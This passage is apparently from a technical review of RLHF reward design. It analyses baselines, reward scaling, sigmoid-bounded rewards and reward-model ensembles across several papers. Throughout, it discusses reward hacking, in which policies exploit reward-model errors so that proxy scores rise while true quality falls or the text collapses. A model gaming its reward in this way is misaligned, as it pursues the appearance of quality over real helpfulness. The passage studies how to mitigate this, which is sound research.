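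Suppose B's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, so the ratios are 1.5 for B and 0.875 for A, and the algorithm caps ratios at 1.2. The exact gradient is 0.21. With the cap, raw scores of 1 for A and 2 for B give 0.126, while contrastive rewards give 0.176, which is closer to the exact value. Raw scores of 101 and 102 fit the preference data equally well, but they give a capped update of −4.07, which makes B less likely even though it scores higher. PPO's clipping rule differs somewhat from this simple cap, and its critic removes most of the offset before clipping, so the effect should be small unless the critic is poor.

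A discount on future reward would also break the invariance. Shen and colleagues' appendix lists a PPO discount factor of 0.95 per token and a separate smoothing parameter of 1. RLHF normally uses no discount, so the two values may have been swapped by mistake. If they weren't, a score of 4.2 is discounted to 2.51 when the response ends ten tokens later and to 1.51 when it ends twenty tokens later, so raw scores favor short answers. Subtracting a stored mean of 4.0 first leaves 0.2, which becomes 0.12 and 0.07 over the same distances. Subtraction would then remove nearly all the pressure towards short answers on that prompt, an effect unrelated to uncertainty in the reward model.

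### The multiplier λ is a change in β

If training multiplies the contrastive reward by Shen and colleagues' λ and leaves the KL penalty alone, the objective becomes

E[λ·r_c(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = λ·( E[r_c(x,y)] − (β/λ)·KL(π‖π_ref) )

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so setting λ = 4 gives the same optimum as dividing β by 4. In the two-response example with β = 1, the rewards become −0.8 and 3.2, the weights are 0.36 and 4.91, and B's probability is 93%. This matches the result for β = 0.25 in the earlier table, where KL was 1.27, compared with 0.11 for β = 1. At Shen and colleagues' setting of β = 0.05, λ = 4 would give an effective β of 0.0125.

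The formulas apply λ only to the reward, and the appendix reports β = 0.05 without mentioning a matching change to the KL penalty. Used this way, λ would have weakened the penalty relative to the reward. If the experiments also rescaled the penalty, λ multiplied the whole training signal and probably made little difference to the policy's updates, because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

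Removing the scaling step would change the effective KL penalty in the same direction. Dividing scores by a running standard deviation of 3, again with the KL penalty unchanged, raises the effective β from 0.05 to 0.15. If the PPO baseline kept that division while the contrastive run had λ = 4, their effective penalties would differ by a factor of 12. These numbers are hypothetical, since Shen and colleagues report neither the values of λ nor the final KL of their models. But a difference of that size could easily produce a better or worse policy even if subtraction had no effect.

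The definition of λ also makes it unstable. Let M be the average stored mean over the prompts and D the policy's average improvement on it. The running mean of the raw scores is then M + D and that of the contrastive rewards is D, so

λ = (M + D)/D = 1 + M/D

At the start the policy is the SFT model, so D should be zero apart from sampling noise. With M = 2 and β = 0.05:

| Average improvement D | λ | Effective β |
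|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −39 | None: the reward changes sign |
| 0.05 | 41 | 0.0012 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.025 |

A negative λ trains the policy towards low-scoring responses. This could easily happen in the first few updates. Shen and colleagues used batches of 64, and if scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average contrastive reward in the first batch is 0 give or take 0.14. It is negative about half the time. A practical implementation would need a lower bound on the denominator, a warm-up period or a cap on λ, and the appendix describes none of these. (It does list a λ of 1, but that is the smoothing parameter, which PPO also calls λ.)

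Once D is reliably positive, λ falls as the policy improves, so the effective β starts very low and rises, but with M = 2 it never reaches 0.05. The formula also brings back the arbitrary offset that subtraction removed. Adding 100 to every score leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but raises M from 2 to 102, so λ goes from 4 to about 153 when D = 0.67. If M is −2, λ is −2 at the same D, and the policy learns to score worse.

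### Baselines that follow the policy

Like RLOO and GRPO, ReMax takes its baseline from the current policy. It generates one extra response by taking the most probable token at each step, and subtracts that greedy response's score. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. For the earlier prompt with a stored mean of 4 and responses scoring 4, 5, 5 and 6, the methods compare as follows:

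| Method | Baseline | Rewards after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stored SFT mean | 4 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| ReMax, if the greedy response scores 5 | 5 | −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| RLOO | 5.33, 5, 5, 4.67 | −1.33, 0, 0, 1.33 |
| GRPO | 5, then divide by 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, would give −1, 0, 0 and 1. Han and Hu point out that Dr. GRPO differs from RLOO only by a constant factor, here 3/4, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

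Subtracting the stored mean before applying any of these methods has no effect. The scores become 0, 1, 1 and 2, their mean falls from 5 to 1, and every difference from the mean stays the same. The cancellation is exact for each group of samples, so it also holds with clipping. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels a positive λ, since multiplying the scores by 4 multiplies their standard deviation by 4. The KL penalty is a separate term in GRPO's loss, as *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) sets out, so its weight against the normalised reward doesn't change either. In RLOO and Dr. GRPO, λ doesn't cancel and still acts on β.

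A stored baseline can therefore only replace the group mean, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much variance each one adds. Han and Hu's variance formulas simplify when no ratios are clipped, the average gradient is small and the reward is unrelated to the gradient's size. Compared with a perfect baseline, a stored baseline that is off from the policy's mean reward by d standard deviations then multiplies the variance by 1 + d², while a leave-one-out baseline from n responses multiplies it by 1 + 1/(n − 1).

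With n = 8, the leave-one-out factor is 1.14. A stored mean of five SFT scores starts at about 1.20 because of sampling error alone, so it is slightly worse from the first update. With n = 4, the leave-one-out factor is 1.33, and the stored mean is better until the policy has improved by roughly 0.37 standard deviations. After an improvement of three standard deviations, the stored mean's factor is above 10. In practice, longer responses tend to have larger gradients and often score higher, so Han and Hu warn that even the exact mean may be far from the best baseline.

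The remaining benefit is mostly reduced computation. A stored mean works with one response per prompt, whereas RLOO and GRPO need at least two and ReMax needs an extra greedy response. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proposes shrinkage baselines, which reduce noise by pulling each prompt's estimate towards an average over prompts. Pulling a small group's mean towards the stored mean could also reduce noise, at least early in training.

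Some recent evidence suggests that the choice of baseline matters little when training is otherwise stable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a baseline of 0 the model learned only from correct answers, and with a baseline of 1 only from incorrect ones. Both versions solved about as many problems on the first attempt as standard GRPO. The runs used fresh responses from the current policy, which limits the bias from clipping. The question isn't settled, since the paper notes that earlier work found an advantage for learning from incorrect answers alone. The experiments also tested reasoning tasks rather than human preferences.

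In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies against learned reward models using Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the current policy's mean score from every score. When a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell. The gold reward model scored the final model's summaries above human-written ones 21% of the time, compared with 16% for the SFT model.

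Larger groups did not help, as they should have if better centring made training robust to reward-model errors. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 responses gave win rates of 26%, 21% and 23%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a Qwen2.5 1.5B policy fell from 38% before reinforcement learning to 27% after it. Dr. GRPO did much better on summaries, where it raised a 3B Qwen model from 36% to 90%. Centring is compatible with successful training, but these results give no sign that it prevents reward hacking.

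Ono and colleagues point out that a large error on one response shifts the group mean for all the others. A stored mean avoids this. If the reward model mistakenly gives the worst of the four responses a 10 instead of a 4, the group mean rises to 6.5 and the best response, which scored 6, now counts as below average. With the stored mean, the best response still gets +2. But the misscored response gets +6, so the policy still learns most from the error.

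### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what produced Shen and colleagues' gains, researchers could train PPO on five versions of the reward, with the same SFT model, reward model and prompts, and without dividing by the running standard deviation:

| Run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Raw | r |
| Subtraction only | r − m |
| Rescaling only | λ·r |
| Full method | λ·(r − m) |
| Shuffled means | r − m, with m taken from another prompt |

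The rescaling-only run would replay the values of λ recorded during the full method, so that both have the same effective β at every step. Each version would need several random seeds and several values of β, with a gold reward plotted against KL. Comparing the versions at equal KL would avoid mistaking the effect of a weaker penalty for that of a better reward.

If λ explains the gains, rescaling alone should match the full method, and subtraction alone should match raw scores. If the prompt-specific baseline matters, subtraction alone should learn faster than raw scores, and shuffling the means should remove that advantage. If shuffled means do just as well, the critic must already be correcting for the offsets. If subtraction only reduces noise, it should follow the same curve of gold reward against KL in fewer steps, and its lead should shrink as batch size grows.

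## Passing the subtracted reward through a sigmoid

Subtracting the reference reward doesn't change the best policy, but passing the result through a nonlinear function does. With a sigmoid, which flattens at high values, one extra point of reward adds a lot near the reference reward and almost nothing far above it. The reference reward therefore determines where further increases in the score stop adding much.

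Two papers build rewards this way but report different results for the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of a sigmoid and find that it beats the raw reward at every distance from the SFT model. Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid itself, and in their main comparison the policy trained with the log-sigmoid finished slightly worse than the SFT model.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid reward

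Call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues want the policy to write what the SFT model would write, restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x,y)

They raise the probability to the power 1/β to control how strongly it counts. The RLHF optimum for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(u(x,y)/β), so the two match if u is log P(good|x,y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of beating the reference is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

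u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x))

With β = 1, this amounts to drawing responses from the SFT model and keeping each one only if a simulated judge prefers it to the reference. In the two-response example, A scores 1, B scores 2 and the mean reference reward is 1.2. A beats the reference 45% of the time and B 69%. Out of 1,000 draws, 800 are A and 200 are B, and the judge keeps 360 and 138 of them. B's share rises from 20% to 28%, compared with 40% under the raw reward. A smaller β makes the test stricter. A response has to win two comparisons in a row at β = 0.5 and ten at β = 0.1.

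Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 4.60 and 6.91 points above the reference, so at β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by e^2.31, or about 10. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably, so a tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

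### Where to put the reference

The slope of the log-sigmoid, 1 − σ(r − r_ref), is close to 1 for rewards far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.018 four points above it. The choice of reference can therefore turn the effect on or off. If we set the reference to 5 in the two-response example, both responses are on the steep part of the curve and B's probability is 40%, as with the raw reward. If we set it to −3, both are on the flat part and B's probability stays at 20%.

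For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores. They wanted a level that the policy could reach and at which the reward model's scores were still meaningful. To estimate it from their 64 samples per prompt, they trained one model to predict the mean score and another to predict the standard deviation. They assumed the scores were normally distributed, which puts the 85th percentile about one standard deviation above the mean. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough.

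Without centring, when the reference was 0 for every prompt, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward. Preference data don't determine the offset of each prompt's scores, so a fixed reference falls at an arbitrary point on each prompt. In the earlier example, the slope at the SFT model's average score would be 0.018 on the easy prompt, where the average is 4, and 0.73 on the hard prompt, where it is −1. The policy would learn almost nothing from the easy prompt, possibly only because the reward model gives it a high offset. With centring, the offset appears in both r and r_ref and cancels.

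### Results for a single goal

Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used half of each Anthropic dataset for the reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning, then plotted win rates against KL. The log-sigmoid reward did better than the raw reward at every level of KL, for both goals and with both judges. Subtraction alone made no difference, so the gain seems to depend on combining the log-sigmoid with the subtracted reference.

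One judge was a PaLM 2 model that compared each response with a random response from the SFT model. The other was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which counted a response as a win if it scored above the SFT model's 85th percentile for helpfulness or 95th for harmlessness. This second measure somewhat favours the log-sigmoid reward, because both give little or no extra credit for scoring far above a threshold. But the results were consistent across other thresholds, and the PaLM 2 comparison doesn't use a threshold.

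The policies also changed as the derivation predicts. At about the same KL, the log-sigmoid policy wrote fewer responses with very low or very high scores. With raw rewards, the helpfulness policy increasingly formatted its answers as lists, and the harmlessness policy kept advising people to see a therapist, a lawyer or another professional. Both patterns were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward.

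### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response with M responses from the SFT model and averages the results:

r_PAR = (1/M)·[σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M)]

This is the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's response would beat an SFT response. Using the five stored scores per prompt from the earlier example, the response scoring 4.2 on the easy prompt gets 0.55 and the one scoring 0.5 on the hard prompt gets 0.81. If the policy then finds an error that earns it a 10 on the hard prompt, its contrastive reward jumps from 1.5 to 11, while its PAR reward rises only from 0.81 to just under 1.

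Two design principles motivate the sigmoid. The reward should be bounded, because very high scores often reflect reward hacking and make the critic harder to train. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because raising a low score is safer than raising a high one. Centring the reward puts a typical response near zero at the start of training, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The PAR paper's tests of other curves support centring in particular. Centred curves gave higher win rates than uncentred ones, and even with a single reference response PAR did much better than an uncentred sigmoid. A policy trained with a steeper sigmoid, shifted three points to the right, learned slowly and later hacked the reward. That sigmoid's slope at zero is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, so this result mainly confirms that a policy needs some signal when it starts.

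The argument about the critic is weaker. PAR's critic loss was lower and steadier than plain PPO's, but critic loss is a squared error that depends on the scale of the reward, so squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowers it even if the critic's predictions are no better relative to the spread of the rewards. Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, the bound is a million, which is too large to help explain training. It is more useful to know that a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

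A critic can be unstable even when the rewards are bounded. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), the rewards were 0 or 1, but a critic with an unbounded output predicted values outside this range and training became unstable. Restricting the critic's predictions to this range fixed the problem.

### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. They compared the trained policies with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and adjusting for response length. A policy as good as the SFT model would score 50%.

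| Reward | Length-controlled win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% |

Plain PPO's 0.1% means the policy had stopped producing usable text. When asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy from one such run strung together phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. PAR clearly prevented that failure, but the baseline was unusually fragile. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, a tenth of the value Shen and colleagues used, and Fu and colleagues tuned their settings so that the proxy reward would keep growing. These choices suit a study of reward hacking but make the baseline a poor measure of how well PPO can do.

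Simpler changes also helped in the paper's experiments. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 increased plain PPO's win rate and lowered its proxy reward, and so did lowering a cap on the reward. The table doesn't include either version.

The min-max scaling result suggests that much of PAR's advantage over plain PPO could come from a stronger effective penalty. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range. At any given moment this is a linear transformation that uses no reference response, so it has the same effect on the optimum as raising β. If scores have ranged over 20 points, the effective β is 0.1 instead of 0.005. Min-max scaling reached 67.0%, 3.8 points behind PAR, a gap that chance alone could produce on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Dividing by the running standard deviation did not prevent reward hacking, but a standard deviation is usually much smaller than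 the full range, so dividing by it would raise the effective β by less.

PAR did have an advantage in longer training. Its win rate stayed high over a second epoch, while the win rates for min-max scaling and averaged reward models declined.

The baselines don't include plain subtraction, so the comparison can't show how much the sigmoid adds to a contrastive reward. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compared the RLHF objective with and without the subtracted reference term and generally got better win rates without it when β was small. It attributes this to lower variance in the gradient estimates. Estimating the reference score from samples also adds noise, so plain subtraction might not have been a strong baseline at β = 0.005.

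The sigmoid also doesn't remove the incentive to hack. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference score tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. But PAR still gives a response scoring 0.99 a higher reward than one scoring 0.8. At β = 0.005, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e^(0.19/0.005), or e^38. PAR must therefore work by slowing the policy's progress into the unreliable region, and Fu and colleagues agree that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. They describe the main benefit as a longer period in which to stop safely, and say the effect on the best checkpoint's win rate is limited.

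### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Anthropic's helpfulness data with four base models and three algorithms. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that doesn't clip its updates. The percentages in the table are win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5-nano. Each is based on 256 test prompts, so the margins of error are around 5 or 6 points.

| | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
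|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Plain win rate declines after about 10,000 steps while its proxy reward keeps rising; PAR's win rate keeps improving | Plain falls to 40%; PAR stays near 74% | Both mostly stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Plain falls to 0%; PAR stable | Plain falls to 0%; PAR improves modestly | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Plain collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Plain falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62% |
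| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Plain ends near 84%, PAR near 81% |

PAR helped most where plain training broke down completely. In several of those runs, the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, and then both collapsed. A falling proxy reward means that training has become unstable, which is different from reward hacking and might also be prevented by a lower learning rate or a larger β. PAR had no clear advantage on Qwen3-4B-Base with any algorithm. DPO did better than both versions in several settings, including Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, where DPO reached about 74%.

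To check the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers labelled 200 comparisons between PAR and reference responses. Their labels gave PAR win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about 75% of examples and with each other on 78%. This makes PAR's own win rate more credible, but none of the comparisons involved plain PPO.

GRPO's normalisation probably explains why PAR mattered less there. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, centring and dividing by the standard deviation cancel only a constant shift or rescaling, so a nonlinear curve does survive them. But the division restores the overall size of the signal, which the flat part of the sigmoid was meant to shrink. Take four responses scoring 0, 1, 1 and 2 points above a single reference, and then four that are all four points higher:

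| Scores above the reference | PAR rewards | After GRPO's normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | −1.55, 0.15, 0.15, 1.25 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.982, 0.993, 0.993, 0.998 | −1.65, 0.31, 0.31, 1.04 |

The rewards in the second group differ by less than 0.02, but GRPO pushes the policy about as hard as before. With raw scores, both groups would give −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so PAR reduces the credit for the top response but doesn't stop the policy from climbing towards higher scores. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO also normalises its advantages, but it includes the KL penalty in the reward, so when the PAR rewards flatten out, differences in the penalty make up more of the remaining variation in reward. In GRPO the penalty is a separate term, so its share doesn't grow in this way.

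One independent group has tested PAR, also with GRPO. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on two Qwen3 models. On Anthropic's data, an AI judge gave PAR average scores of 0.849 and 0.876, against 0.835 and 0.867 for plain GRPO. On mathematics, PAR scored 39.33 and 54.97, against 39.81 and 54.78 for plain GRPO.

These results are weaker evidence about PAR than they seem. The mathematics rewards are 0 or 1, so any increasing function of them takes only two values per prompt, and GRPO's normalisation produces essentially the same advantages with or without PAR. If the reference was the same for every response in a group, the differences on mathematics are noise. On Anthropic's data, the average reward-model score was 0.051 before training and about 0.084 after it. A sigmoid is almost exactly linear over such a small range (σ(0.1) is 0.52498, and the linear approximation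 gives 0.525). Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, GRPO's normalisation would have removed nearly all of PAR's effect there as well.

A standard sigmoid therefore suits scores on the Bradley-Terry scale and needs adjusting for others. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) makes such an adjustment for image models. Its reward is shaped roughly like the log-sigmoid, with a slope near 1 below a target and near 0 above it, but the bend is half as wide as the interquartile range of the scores on real images. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a hard threshold as the best reward in its theoretical model, then replaces it with a sigmoid of adjustable steepness because small changes near a hard threshold would flip the reward. Fu and colleagues leave open which steepness is best.

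The reference can also change during training. *RRC* (2026) describes a common way to use reward models that compare two responses directly, in which the reward is the probability that a response beats the current policy's greedy response. Because that reference improves with the policy, the reward needn't level off as the policy improves on the SFT model. This keeps the signal strong but removes the stopping point that a fixed reference provides.

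### Why the papers disagree about log-sigmoid

Both papers find that the log-sigmoid reward is better than the raw one. In Fu and colleagues' table, it scores 47.6%, compared with 0.1% for plain PPO. The papers disagree about whether the log-sigmoid reward is enough to prevent overoptimisation, and the value of β explains at least part of the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues tried several values of β for each reward. For helpfulness, the smallest they used with the log-sigmoid was about 0.020, four times Fu and colleagues' 0.005. In terms of the simulated judge, a response had to win about 50 comparisons in a row at β = 0.020 and 200 at β = 0.005. A response that wins 99.9% of the time is then favored over one that wins 99% by a factor of about 1.6 at β = 0.020 and 6.1 at β = 0.005, compared with 1.01 in the original example. These small values of β therefore remove much of the protection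 against chasing tiny improvements.

The same β applied to PAR, so it can't explain why PAR held up. The slopes of the two curves suggest a reason. A small gain in score is worth the slope times the gain, so it trades off against the KL penalty as a raw reward would with β divided by the slope:

| Score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid slope | Sigmoid slope | Equivalent β, log-sigmoid | Equivalent β, sigmoid |
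|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Well above the reference, the curves are nearly identical. At and below the reference, the log-sigmoid is steeper, and Fu and colleagues also gave it a higher reference, the 85th percentile. If scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, a typical response at the start of training is one point below that reference and has an equivalent β of about 0.007, compared with about 0.020 under PAR. The PAR run therefore had a penalty roughly three times as strong from the start, and its reward also levelled off about a point sooner. Using the same β for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair.

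Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar KL after training had converged, while Fu and colleagues compared them after one epoch, regardless of KL. The models, preference data and judges also differed, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

The log-sigmoid also differs from PAR in theory, because it has an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound. A response 10 points below the reference gets about −10 from the log-sigmoid and nearly 0 from PAR. When Fu and colleagues presented their work at ICML in 2025, their first principle was that the reward should be "upper bounded", which the log-sigmoid satisfies. The later version requires it to be "bounded", which rules the log-sigmoid out. Large negative rewards could plausibly disturb the critic, but Fu and colleagues plot critic losses only for PAR and plain PPO, so the plots don't show whether this happened in the log-sigmoid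 run. Having no lower bound is also useful, because the policy still gets a strong push to improve on a very bad response, whereas PAR barely distinguishes a response 10 points below the reference from one 6 points below it.

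## Scoring with several reward models instead of one

Subtracting a stored mean doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so if the reward model overrates a bad response, the policy still learns to write it. A reward model ensemble can shrink or reverse that difference, as long as the other models don't also overrate the bad response.

One good reward model would be enough if developers could identify it in advance, but they can't do that from validation loss. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. A developer choosing by validation loss could easily have picked a model that the policy would exploit.

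### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models, all trained to measure the same thing, give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

- Mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- Minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- Variance rule: r̄ − λ_u·V, where V = [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_k − r̄)²]/k

V is the variance of the scores, and λ_u sets how heavily the rule penalises disagreement. The minimum and the variance rule are conservative, because a response needs more than a few enthusiastic models to score well. Here are five models' scores for two responses, with λ_u = 0.5:

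| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 4, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Three of the five models score B below A, but the other two score B high enough that it wins on the mean. A wins under both conservative rules, the minimum and the variance rule. The choice of rule therefore changes the best policy. With β = 1, the mean multiplies the odds of B over A by e^0.5, or about 1.65, while both conservative rules multiply them by about 0.41.

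The result depends on λ_u. B and A tie under the variance rule when λ_u is about 0.18. At 0.1, B scores 2.22 and wins again. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, which grows in proportion to the scores.

Conservative rules help only if the models disagree more about some responses than others. If the variance were 2.8 for every response to a prompt, the variance rule would lower every score by 1.4, which would leave the best policy unchanged, just as subtracting a stored mean does. With five models whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum falls below the mean by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and with three models by 0.85. If the spread is the same for every response, this average reduction doesn't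 change the best policy either, and taking the minimum only adds noise.

Taking the mean of the scores reduces errors that are independent across models. If each model's score has an error of about 1 point, the mean of five has an error of about 0.45. Averaging can't reduce an error that all the models share, and no conservative rule can detect one.

### The experiments of Coste and colleagues

In Coste and colleagues' version of the synthetic set-up, the policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations, then used it to generate two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The gold model labelled which response in each pair was better. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels.

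Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with the same settings, except for the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion. The researchers also considered giving each model a different part of the data, but training on less data makes each model worse.

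The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL of about 8.4, which took roughly 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation. Taking the mean did when the labels were noisy, but its final score was still far above a single model's.

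Averaging alone could produce gains of this size. Suppose the true quality of the responses and the error of each reward model both have a standard deviation of 1, and all are independent and normally distributed. Choosing the best of n responses by the mean score of five models then gains 29% more true quality than choosing by one model's score, for any n, since √(2/1.2) = 1.29. If the errors are twice as large, the improvement is 67%. This example shows why noisier labels make an ensemble more valuable even without a conservative rule, but it doesn't model the actual experiment, because selection by a proxy of this kind never causes overoptimisation.

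A percentage gain also depends on where zero falls on the gold score's scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single model's. The results are for 25% label noise and, for the variance rule, λ_u = 0.5.

| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
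| 44M | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3B | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7M | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the 75% gain in gold score corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, and the mean does almost as well as the variance rule. The conservative rules have a clearer advantage under PPO. With the smallest proxies, the mean is no better than a single model, while the minimum wins 57.9% of comparisons and the variance rule wins 59.0%.

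PPO also optimises the reward more strongly. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance. With noisy labels, averaging the reward models gave its best final score at β = 0.1.

The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models' scores differed during PPO. When they optimised the mean with noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew to about two and a half times its starting value. Under the variance rule, with λ_u at only 0.1, it grew by about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding responses that some models scored too highly, and the variance penalty discouraged such responses.

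A slower policy could also look more robust if training stops after a fixed number of steps, and most of these runs stopped at 3,000. That explanation is less likely given the longer runs with noisy labels and β = 0.01, where the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best levels for 10,000 steps.

In sample answers, the ensemble prevented repetition but not factual errors. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with a single reward model answered Seattle-Tacoma, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The two policies trained with the conservative rules gave shorter answers without the repetition, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown.

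The gains persisted across proxy sizes and amounts of training data. Four models did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four. Most reasonable values of λ_u worked. But each comparison seems to use only one set of five reward models, so the results don't show how much the benefit varies between ensembles.

Tests with human preferences give less support to the conservative rules. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, using ensembles of five models. In best-of-n sampling, the differences were small and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task, and the minimum did worst overall.

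### Each model has its own zero point

Preference data don't determine the offset of a reward model's scores on a prompt, so it can differ between members of an ensemble. These offsets don't affect how responses to the prompt rank under the mean, because they shift every response's score by the same amount, but they can reverse the ranking under the conservative rules.

If model 1 in the earlier example had learned an offset of −5 on this prompt, it would score A at −3 and B at 0 and fit the preference data exactly as well as before.

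| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | −3 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 4, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

B still leads by 0.5 on the mean, but now it also wins under both conservative rules. Model 1 gives both responses their lowest score, so the minimum rule now uses only model 1's scores, and model 1 overrates B the most. The variance rule fails because the offset moves model 1's score for B closer to the other models' scores and its score for A further away. The ensemble now appears less certain about A, even though its members agreed on A before the offset.

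Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty when training each reward model:

η·(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))²

Here η is a small positive number. The penalty pushes a pair of scores like 102 and 101, which sum to 203, towards 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0. The difference stays at 1, so the model fits the recorded choice equally well. All the models learn from the same pairs, so they should end up with roughly the same zero point, at least on prompts like those in the training data. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this correction because the labels already fix the zero point.

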